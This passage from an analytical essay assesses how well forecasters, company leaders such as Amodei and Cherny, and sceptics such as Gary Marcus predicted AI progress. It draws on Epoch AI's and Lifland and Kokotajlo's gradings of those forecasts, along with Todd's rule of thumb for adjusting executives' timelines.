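| Amodei, January 2026: most or all engineering may be end to end | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet |
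| Cherny, February 2026: the title "software engineer" could be gone | End of 2026 | Still in use, with less than four weeks left |

Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on a hard mathematics benchmark (40%, against an actual 40.7%), fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%.

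Individual sceptics have a mixed record too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list of hard ones by the end of 2025. But he called a forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", and AI later solved hundreds of open problems.

People have thus tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise, while company leaders have expected agents to do the job itself sooner than they have. The sample of forecasts is small, but the pattern makes sense if benchmarks measure the parts of the job that agents learn fastest.

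Todd suggests that what company leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. By that rule, Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months for end-to-end engineering would become six months to three years, with the range ending in January 2029. The rule is based on fairly short forecasts, so it may not hold for OpenAI's target of March 2028. It can't be applied to the 90% fall in demand for engineers, because Amodei has not said when to expect it.
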